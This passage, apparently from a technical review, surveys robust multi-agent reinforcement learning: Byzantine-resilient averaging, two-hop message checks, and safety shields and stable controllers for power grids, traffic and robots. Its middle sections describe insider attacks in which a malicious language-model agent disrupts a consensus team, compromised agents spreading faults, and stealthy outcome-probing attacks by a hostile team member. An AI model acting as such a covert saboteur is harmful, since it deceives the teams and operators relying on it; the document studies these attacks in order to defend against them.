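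Their own algorithm applies the f-trimmed mean to the critics. They prove that the honest agents come to agree if each critic has a single parameter, but the value they agree on may keep changing. In a test, ten agents, two of them malicious, evaluated a random policy in a navigation task. The algorithm did best overall against three kinds of false messages. Under another rule, which adopts the message closest to most of the others, the honest agents agreed closely but their estimates were poor.

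### Checking messages over two hops

Lee and Panagou recover the exact result by assuming a weaker attacker. Every agent is honest, but the attacker can alter or block up to F transmissions in each time step. Each agent then does the following:

1. It updates its critic and its model of the team's reward, and sends the parameters to its neighbours together with its identity.
2. It forwards the messages it has received to all its neighbours.
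3. For every other agent, it collects the copies that have arrived by different routes, either directly or through one intermediary.
4. It accepts the most common version if there are at least r − F identical copies, where r is a number that depends on the network. Otherwise it ignores that agent for this step.
5. It averages its own parameters with the ones it has accepted.

With F = 1 and r = 3, an agent needs two matching copies. If three routes connect two agents, the attacker can spoil only one of them, so at least two correct copies arrive and the attacker cannot produce two matching false ones.

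The network must also satisfy what Lee and Panagou call (r, r′)-redundancy. With F = 1 and r = 3, any two agents must have either at least three such routes between them or none, and the pairs with at least three must connect the whole team. Excluding pairs with only one or two routes keeps acceptance mutual. With two routes, an attacker could block a copy in one direction only, so A would accept B but B would not accept A. When acceptance is always mutual, the averaging preserves the mean, unlike trimming.

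Lee and Panagou prove that linear critics converge to the same limits as without an attack. The policies converge to the same kind of stationary point as without an attack. Redundancy, unlike robustness, is easy to check, in a time that grows with the cube of the number of agents.

Neither the warehouses' chain nor their grid has enough links. On the grid, no two warehouses have more than two routes of this kind between them. One design that works is to link each of three hub agents to every other agent. For sixteen warehouses, this takes 42 links, compared with 24 on the grid and 15 in the chain.

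Forwarding also adds traffic and exposes each agent's parameters to more of the team. Lee and Panagou first developed the approach for Q-learning in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026), where an agent accepts a value only after receiving 3F + 1 matching copies. They note that the number of forwarded values can grow with the square of an agent's number of neighbours. A hub with 15 neighbours might have to forward 225 values per step.

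In the test of the actor-critic version, ten agents learned to form a circle while an attacker altered one or two transmissions at a time. Over five runs, the method matched the rewards of a team under no attack. Two methods based on trimming and a team without any defence earned less. The method worked even though the agents used neural networks, which fall outside the conditions of the proof.

The comparison overstates this method's advantage, because the attack was exactly the kind the method assumes, whereas trimming also has to cope with agents that lie. If warehouse B itself sends false parameters, every route delivers the same false copy and the other warehouses accept it. Checking over two hops therefore protects a team from bad links but not from bad members, and it does not contradict the impossibility theorem.

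### Probing a system through its outcomes

Zhang and Zavlanos warn that others could use methods like theirs to attack "black-box" cyber or physical systems, meaning systems whose workings the attacker does not know. They call for work on this risk but describe no attack or defence.

A zeroth-order learner uses only measured outcomes to find changes that raise the team's return. An attacker could use the same kind of search to find changes that lower it, so keeping the design secret is not enough to protect the system.

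A hostile team member has an advantage over an outsider because the averaging already gives it an estimate of the team's return. It would also be hard to detect from its experiments alone, since in this method every honest agent randomly changes its policy in every episode.

An attacker's main obstacle is the number of trials needed. Noise in the measured outcomes increases that number, as it does for an honest learner. Physical systems are also slow. At one trial per hour, 10,000 trials take more than a year. This protection disappears if the attacker has an accurate simulator, or if the target is software that answers thousands of requests per second.

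These limits suggest some general defences:

- Operators can restrict how often and how far any one party may change an input.
- They can report outcomes less precisely or with a delay, although honest agents then learn more slowly too.
- They can look for long series of small variations from one source, while allowing for ordinary exploration.
- They can enforce physical safety limits that no learned policy can override.

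Direct evidence of zeroth-order attacks on learning teams is lacking, but a related experiment shows that an attacker may need little inside knowledge. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used teams of four agents, with GPT-4o as the language model. Three honest agents started at random positions on a line and had ten rounds of messages and moves to gather at one point. Each had instructions to be stubborn, suggestible or neutral.

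| Fourth agent | Share of runs in which the honest agents gathered |
|---|---|
| Neutral and honest | 95% |
| Malicious, following a written instruction | 86% |
| Malicious, trained, and knowing the others' types | 83% |
| Malicious, trained, and inferring the others' types | 84% |

Hiding the types gave the team almost no protection, because the attacker identified them all after watching one episode. This was an easy case because there were only three types and their instructions made them behave differently. The attacker had also trained on a model built from 1,000 recorded interactions with similar agents, so it did not learn from outcomes alone.

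Each row covers 500 runs, which is enough to show that a malicious member did harm, but the small differences among the three attackers could be due to chance. The effect also varied with the mix of agent types. With two stubborn agents and one neutral one, the honest agents gathered more often with either trained attacker (96 per cent of runs) than with no attacker (82 per cent).

### Faulty members of language-model teams

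Agents that average numbers with a hostile member can end up agreeing on the wrong value. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) reports that teams of language models more often fail to agree at all, which is easier to notice than agreement on a false value. The teams included a controlled share of Byzantine agents and had to settle on a value that an honest agent had proposed at the start. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Wolf and colleagues in which one deceptive agent cancelled the benefit of combining several models.

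The classical guarantees against Byzantine agents do not directly apply to teams of language-model agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that these guarantees assume deterministic agents whose behaviour others can verify. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an unexpected answer does not prove that the agent is faulty.

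The guarantees also assume a fixed, known number of Byzantine agents. In a language-model team, one compromised agent's messages can compromise others, so the number can grow while the team works. In the earlier trimming example, if the honest agent that held 7 also starts sending 100, removing one value from each end leaves 3, 4 and 100. The trimmed mean rises from 4.67 to 35.7.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts trimming and network robustness to language models that solve problems together. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself instead of relying on the confidence they report, then filters the answers and uses the rest to refine its own. The method is for tasks with objectively verifiable answers, which give an agent some basis for judging what it receives. Warehouse A has no such basis for judging the return that B reports for itself.

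## Keeping power grids, traffic and robots within safe limits

Even a team of honest, well-trained agents can overload a power line, because the limit applies to the total of their actions and each agent sees only its own part. In the same way, several traffic lights can jam a short road by releasing cars onto it together, and two robots can block each other by entering a narrow aisle from opposite ends.

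### Three agents on one line

Suppose three agents draw power from a line with a capacity of 10, and each sees only its own draw. If they cannot communicate, each needs a cap on its own draw, and the caps must add up to at most 10 because all three agents may reach them at the same moment. Equal caps of 3.33 are always safe, but they forbid draws of 6, 1 and 1, which total only 8.

Caps of 6, 2 and 2 would allow those draws but not 1, 6 and 1. No set of caps allows both, because agents 1 and 2 would each need a cap of 6 and could then draw 12 together. Equal caps allow 22 per cent, by volume, of the combinations of draws that total at most 10, and no other caps allow more. For n agents the share is n!/nⁿ, or about one in a million for sixteen agents.

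The agents can recover the lost combinations by announcing the draws they want. They can then add up 6, 1 and 1 and see that the total is safe. This works only if every announcement arrives before any agent acts.

Acting on old information can be dangerous. Suppose three agents share a limit of 10 units, and the last total was 8. If each agent sees 2 units of spare capacity and takes both, the total jumps to 14. If each takes only a third of the spare capacity, the total rises to exactly 10. But if the reading is two steps old, the agents still see 2 spare units after they have used them, so they each take a third again and the total reaches 12 at the next step.

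It is safer to treat the caps as allowances that agents can transfer. Agents 2 and 3 first lower their own caps from 3.33 to 2 and then tell agent 1, which raises its cap only when a message arrives. The caps never total more than 10, even if a message is late or lost, so delays reduce output but not safety. If the agents form a chain and a message takes one step to cross each link, agent 1 can draw 3.33 at first, 4.67 a step later and 6 from then on. In total, the delay reduces what agent 1 can draw by 4 units.

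### Why a good average is not enough

The simplest way to teach a team about a limit is to subtract a penalty from its reward. Suppose the team earns 1 for every unit it delivers and loses 100 each time it overloads the line. A policy that delivers 9.5 units per step with a 1 per cent chance of overload averages 8.5, while one that delivers 8 units and never overloads the line averages 8. Training therefore favours the unsafe policy. A penalty of 200 would reverse the ranking, but the designer has to know in advance that 100 is too low.

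*Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) points out that the right penalty for a car crash would be infinite, which is impractical for a learning algorithm. The agents would also have to crash to learn from the penalty.

A separate limit on the average load doesn't prevent brief overloads either. A line that carries 8 units for 99 steps and 20 units for one step has an average load of 8.12, well below a limit of 10, but the single step could still trip a breaker.

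Designers can instead penalize violations and adjust the penalty during learning, block unsafe actions with a filter called a shield, or allow only controllers of a form they have proved stable.

| Approach | What it guarantees | What an agent must see | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices on violations | An approximately stationary policy, which may break the limits | Data from agents several links away | The limits, but no model of the system |
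| Local shields | No violation at any step, if the model is right and every agent obeys | Its own observations, sometimes with memory | A finite model of everything relevant to safety |
| Controllers of a stable form | Disturbances die out | Its own measurements | How strongly the agents affect one another |

### Prices on violations

*Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* gives each agent i two signals, a reward fᵢ and a safety signal gᵢ. Their discounted sums are Fᵢ and Gᵢ, and Gᵢ must not fall below a threshold cᵢ. The team looks for policies and prices μᵢ that balance the expression

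(1/N) Σᵢ [ Fᵢ + μᵢ (Gᵢ − cᵢ) ]

The policies try to raise this expression, and the prices try to lower it. In each round:

1. Agent i measures its own Gᵢ. It raises its price μᵢ if Gᵢ is below the threshold and lowers the price, but never below zero, if Gᵢ is above it.
2. The agents average estimates of one another's prices and policy parameters over a communication network that may change from round to round.
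3. Agent i adjusts its policy to increase fⱼ + μⱼgⱼ, added up over itself and the agents near it. An agent that is breaking its limit has a high price, so its neighbours also learn to help it.

If policies use states up to p links away and the critic's range is k links, each agent needs states and actions from up to 2p links away, and reward and safety signals from up to k + 2p links away.

The method does not directly cover the shared line, because each gᵢ depends only on agent i's own state and action. A designer could add the line to the model as an extra agent with no choices, whose state is the last total draw. But the line would then be a hub, so the method would no longer be local.

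The guarantee is also weak. The theorem shows that the policies approach a stationary point for the current penalty weights on the constraints, up to an error from ignoring distant agents. The paper notes that such a point may violate the constraints and leaves a bound on violations to future work.

In the test, 25 agents on a five-by-five grid sent packets through 16 shared access points. If two agents sent to the same access point at the same time, both transmissions failed. Each agent also had a transmission budget. Its discounted transmission score had to stay at or above −3.56, where transmitting in every slot would give −10 with the discount factor of 0.9. Over 16 random seeds, the new method earned more reward than an earlier primal-dual method and a version of MAPPO with penalties for exceeding the budget. All three methods started over budget, and the new one was the first to get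 within it and ended with the largest margin.

These results average over agents, time and runs. The reported safety figure is an average over agents, so it doesn't show whether each agent kept to its own budget. The budget is a discounted sum, so an agent could stay silent for ten slots, transmit in every slot from then on, and still satisfy it. Each agent's limit applies to the expected value of that sum, so a single run may exceed the limit. The test is also a weak check of locality, because all 25 agents are within two links of the central one.

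### Shields that block unsafe actions

One kind of shield lists the safe actions at each step, and the agent may choose only from that list. Another kind lets the agent propose an action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Both work from the start of training, when the policy is still random.

A central shield can check joint actions directly, so it would allow draws of 6, 1 and 1. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) divides the checking among several shields, each covering part of the state space. To cross from one part to another, an agent needs approval from the shields on both sides. If the crossing is unsafe, the agent stays where it is and receives a penalty. The agents must exchange messages with a shield before every action.

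Local shields don't need these messages, but they have the same problem as the caps on the line. Each agent picks freely from its own list of actions, so every combination of listed actions must be safe. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) describes a way to build such lists from a central shield. The method starts from one safe joint action and adds options for one agent at a time, keeping an option only if all the resulting combinations are safe.

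On the line, the method could start with each of the three agents drawing 2. Agent 1 goes first and can extend its allowed draws up to 6. After that, agents 2 and 3 can't add any draw above 2. The paper calls agent 1's advantage the "right of way".

The 2022 method requires every agent to work out the same safety-relevant description of the situation. If all three agents could see which of them needed the most power, their shields could give that agent the cap of 6, but here each agent sees only its own draw.

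The 2024 method drops this requirement. Several states may look the same to an agent, so its shield can list only actions that are safe in all of them. Suppose two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. The shield must then fix agent 2's action and let agent 1 adapt, because agent 2 cannot see which state they are in. Melcer and colleagues find such solutions by translating the choices for all states into one logical formula and running a standard solver on it.

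No algorithm can solve this problem in every case. Their algorithm always stops, but it sometimes reports failure even when a suitable shield exists. It also needs a finite model of the environment, which can leave out rewards and other details that don't affect safety.

In one test, two agents had to cross a six-by-six grid without colliding. They could see only adjacent squares unless one of them switched on a flashlight, which then took several steps to recharge. The table gives the average return over ten runs:

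| Recharge time | Local shield, no memory | Local shield, one step of memory | Central shield | No shield | Violations in 100 episodes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 5.1 |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 | 5.2 |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 | 5.5 |

The shielded agents never collided, but staying safe reduced their performance more as the flashlight took longer to recharge. Adding one step of memory recovered much of the lost performance, because an agent that has just observed the other can estimate roughly where it can be next.

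On a ten-by-ten grid, by contrast, agents with a local shield and memory had higher average returns than agents with a central shield or none. Melcer and colleagues suggest that central shields may help learning less than expected because they permit or forbid an agent's action depending on things the agent cannot see. To the agent, the rules appear to change at random.

### How far an agent must see

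In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) give each agent a local shield that tracks every situation that fits what the agent has observed so far and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. In one example, two blind agents cross a small grid without colliding because their shields prescribe a safe sequence of moves from a known starting position.

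They then tested random movements on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles. An agent with a viewing radius of 0 could not see its surroundings, only the rough direction of its target. The figures for agents with shields are for the less restrictive of two designs:

| Agents | Viewing radius | Collision | No safe action to offer | All reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no shield | – | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
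| Two | 0 | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| Two | 1 | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| Two | 2 | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| Three, no shield | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| Three | 1 | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| Three | 2 | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

The fourth column matters as much as the third, because a real robot still has to do something when the shield has no safe action left. Even standing still is dangerous if another robot may move into it. A collision rate of zero therefore does not mean that the agents were safe in every run. The more cautious of the two designs never ran out of safe actions, but it mostly kept the agents where they were. In the same tests, at most 5.5 per cent of its runs ended with all the agents at their targets.

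### Promises between agents

Local lists of allowed actions also become less restrictive if agents can rely on each other's promises. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. Only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe, and the best pair is (1, 0). If each agent may choose only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must choose 0. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 may choose 1, and the team reaches the best pair.

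A contract contains one promise per agent. Before training, an algorithm checks each contract as a whole and keeps it only if the promises together imply safety and the agents can always fulfil them. This check permits circular promises, where agent A relies on agent B and B relies on A. During training, the team tries the approved contracts in turn and increasingly uses those with the highest returns. It switches only between episodes, so it never mixes promises from different contracts.

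For the line, caps of 6, 2 and 2 would be one contract, and caps of 2, 6 and 2 another. The team could learn which agent usually needs the most power. But to switch contracts within an episode, the agents would need a rule that each can follow from its own observations, such as taking turns by the clock.

One test problem shows why promises help. Two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open so that a third can run through. An ordinary local shield keeps the runner out because a holder might walk away. A contract in which the holders promise to stay until the runner reaches the goal lets the runner pass.

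Adalat and colleagues tested six simulated problems, including trains, warehouse robots and a platoon of cars. In three of them, no ordinary local shield could enforce the chosen safety rule. In the other three, the contracts led to higher rewards than ordinary local shields did, and these rewards were close to those of a central controller with a shield.

The team can reach the best safe policy only if one of the listed contracts permits it. The tests used only short formulas for the promises. The guarantee fails if one agent breaks its promise, whether through a fault or on purpose.

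All these shields depend on a correct model. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, presents a way to learn a shield without a model or a written safety rule, but the agents must see the full state.

### Controllers of a stable form

In a power grid, voltages vary continuously, and a finite list of safe actions may be hard to write down. Designers can instead limit the form of each controller so that disturbances always die out.

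Consider a simplified model of three solar inverters along a power line. Each measures how far its own voltage vᵢ is from the target. At every step it changes its reactive power, which shifts voltages, by −k vᵢ. The three voltages then follow

v(t+1) = v(t) − k X v(t)

where X is a matrix with the rows (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 3). Each entry shows how strongly one inverter's reactive power affects the voltage at another.

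If only the inverter at the far end is active, its voltage deviation is multiplied by 1 − 3k at each step. With k = 0.6, the deviation shrinks by a fifth each time and changes sign. But if all three inverters use k = 0.6, each corrects the same disturbance, and a shared deviation roughly doubles in size at every step. The largest eigenvalue of X is 5.05, so the three are stable together only if k is below 2/5.05, or about 0.40.

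Instead of a single number k, each inverter can learn its own curve fᵢ(vᵢ), as long as the ratio fᵢ(vᵢ)/vᵢ stays between two fixed numbers, one above 0 and the other below 0.40. The quantity vᵀX⁻¹v, called a Lyapunov function, then falls at every step. Each inverter has to measure only its own voltage, but the designer needs to know an upper limit on the eigenvalues of X.

The limit on k depends on the network. With ten inverters on the same kind of line, k must be below about 0.045, so controllers that were stable with three inverters can become unstable when neighbours install more. Liang and colleagues treat such changes between training and use as a central problem in power and traffic networks, but their method maximises reward and includes no safety limits.

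Stability also doesn't guarantee that every voltage stays within its limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in either direction, k is 0.3, and the three deviations are −1, 1 and −1. After one step they are −0.7, 1.3 and −0.4. The outer inverters have raised their own low voltages and pushed the middle voltage over its limit. It returns to 0.97 at the next step.

*Distributed Design for Decentralized Control using Chordal Decomposition and ADMM* (2017) focuses on other linear systems where some set of local controllers has a Lyapunov function that is a sum of terms, one per agent, which makes local controllers easier to design. *On the Design of Structured Stabilizers for LTI Systems* (2021) gives an explicit formula for a stabilising local controller and uses a three-part system to show that it can work under weaker conditions than an earlier method.

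*Near-Optimal Distributed Linear-Quadratic Regulator for Networked Systems* (2022) proves that a controller using only the states of nearby agents can be stable and almost as good as a central one. The paper leaves nonlinear systems and hard constraints, such as voltage limits, to future work.

### Stable controllers in separate islands

A learning algorithm could also search among all stabilising controllers instead of only those of a restricted form. With partial information, the stabilising controllers may form separate regions, divided by controllers that do not stabilise the system.

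A single controller is enough to show this. Suppose it measures one signal y of a machine and applies the control −ky, and the machine is stable when every solution s of

s³ + k s² + k s + (5k − 4) = 0

has a negative real part. By a standard test, this requires k > 0.8 and k² > 5k − 4. The second condition is the same as (k − 1)(k − 4) > 0, so the stabilising values are those between 0.8 and 1 and those above 4.

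As a controller approaches the edge of an island, disturbances take longer to die out and the cost grows without limit. A gradient search that starts at k = 0.9 and takes small steps therefore never reaches k = 5, even if the cost there is much lower. A team in the matching game could move from the worse outcome to the better one by accepting a lower reward for a while, but here the search would have to pass through controllers that make the machine unstable.

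Hu and Zheng (2022) explain in *Connectivity of the Feasible and Sublevel Sets of Dynamic Output Feedback Control* that the set of controllers that stabilise a system is connected when the controller observes the full state, but can be highly disconnected when it observes only part of the state.

According to *Aggressive Local Search for Constrained Optimal Control Problems with Many Local Minima* (Ding, Feng and Lavaei, 2019), the number of islands in a network can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, even if the parts of the system form a simple chain. Each island has at least one local optimum. With many islands that are all about equally easy to hit, a random start is unlikely to be on the best one.

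Ding and colleagues found that large steps can help. Their search begins each update with a large step and shortens it until the new controller is stable and performs better than the old one. In simulations, these steps sometimes moved the search from one island to another. They also proved that some sequence of improving steps leads from almost every starting point to the best island. But finding the right step sizes can be difficult, and a large step may also lead to a worse island.

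Jumping from one controller to another would be dangerous on a real power grid, because without a model, the only way to test a controller is to run it. The search should therefore take place in a simulator.

*Escaping Locally Optimal Decentralized Control Polices via Damping* (2019) adds artificial damping to the simulated system. Disturbances then fade faster, so more controllers become stable and the islands merge. In the example with one controller, a damping of 0.15 is enough to close the gap between 1 and 4. The algorithm finds a good controller for the damped system, then gradually removes the damping while adjusting the controller.

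The paper tested this on a system with four state variables and at least five islands. A thousand random starts led to five local optima. At a damping of about 0.2, all the inferior optima had disappeared, and the search followed a single path from there. Removing the damping then led back to a stabilising controller with a lower cost.

Memory can also stop isolated sets of stabilising controllers from limiting a search. *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (2021) proves that if a controller has as many internal variables as the system has state variables, the stabilising controllers form at most two connected sets. The two sets describe the same behaviour in different internal coordinates, so a search can start in either. Hu and Zheng extend the result to controllers that must also limit the effect of outside disturbances. Both results are for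 one controller that receives all the measurements, and they do not carry over to a team whose members each remember only their own measurements.

### From simulation to real systems

Simple versions of these safeguards already run in real systems. Many solar inverters adjust their reactive power according to a fixed voltage curve. Many traffic signals have a conflict monitor, a separate device that switches the lights to flashing if conflicting directions turn green at the same time. The monitor works like a shield for one junction, but it doesn't prevent several junctions from filling the same road.

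The evidence for learned teams is less advanced, because the tests of prices, local shields and contracts all took place in simulation, mostly on small grids. For traffic signals, *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* cites three studies as evidence that policies do better when they also use information from neighbouring agents. This suggests that such policies would improve traffic flow, but it doesn't show that they keep queues within the space available.

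Each guarantee depends on assumptions that may not hold on real equipment. A shield built for robots that stop within one square fails if a wet floor doubles the stopping distance, and a voltage controller can become unstable if the operator reroutes power along a longer line. Melcer and colleagues warn that the model, the safety rule or the software that builds the shield may contain errors, and recommend redundant safety systems for any critical process.
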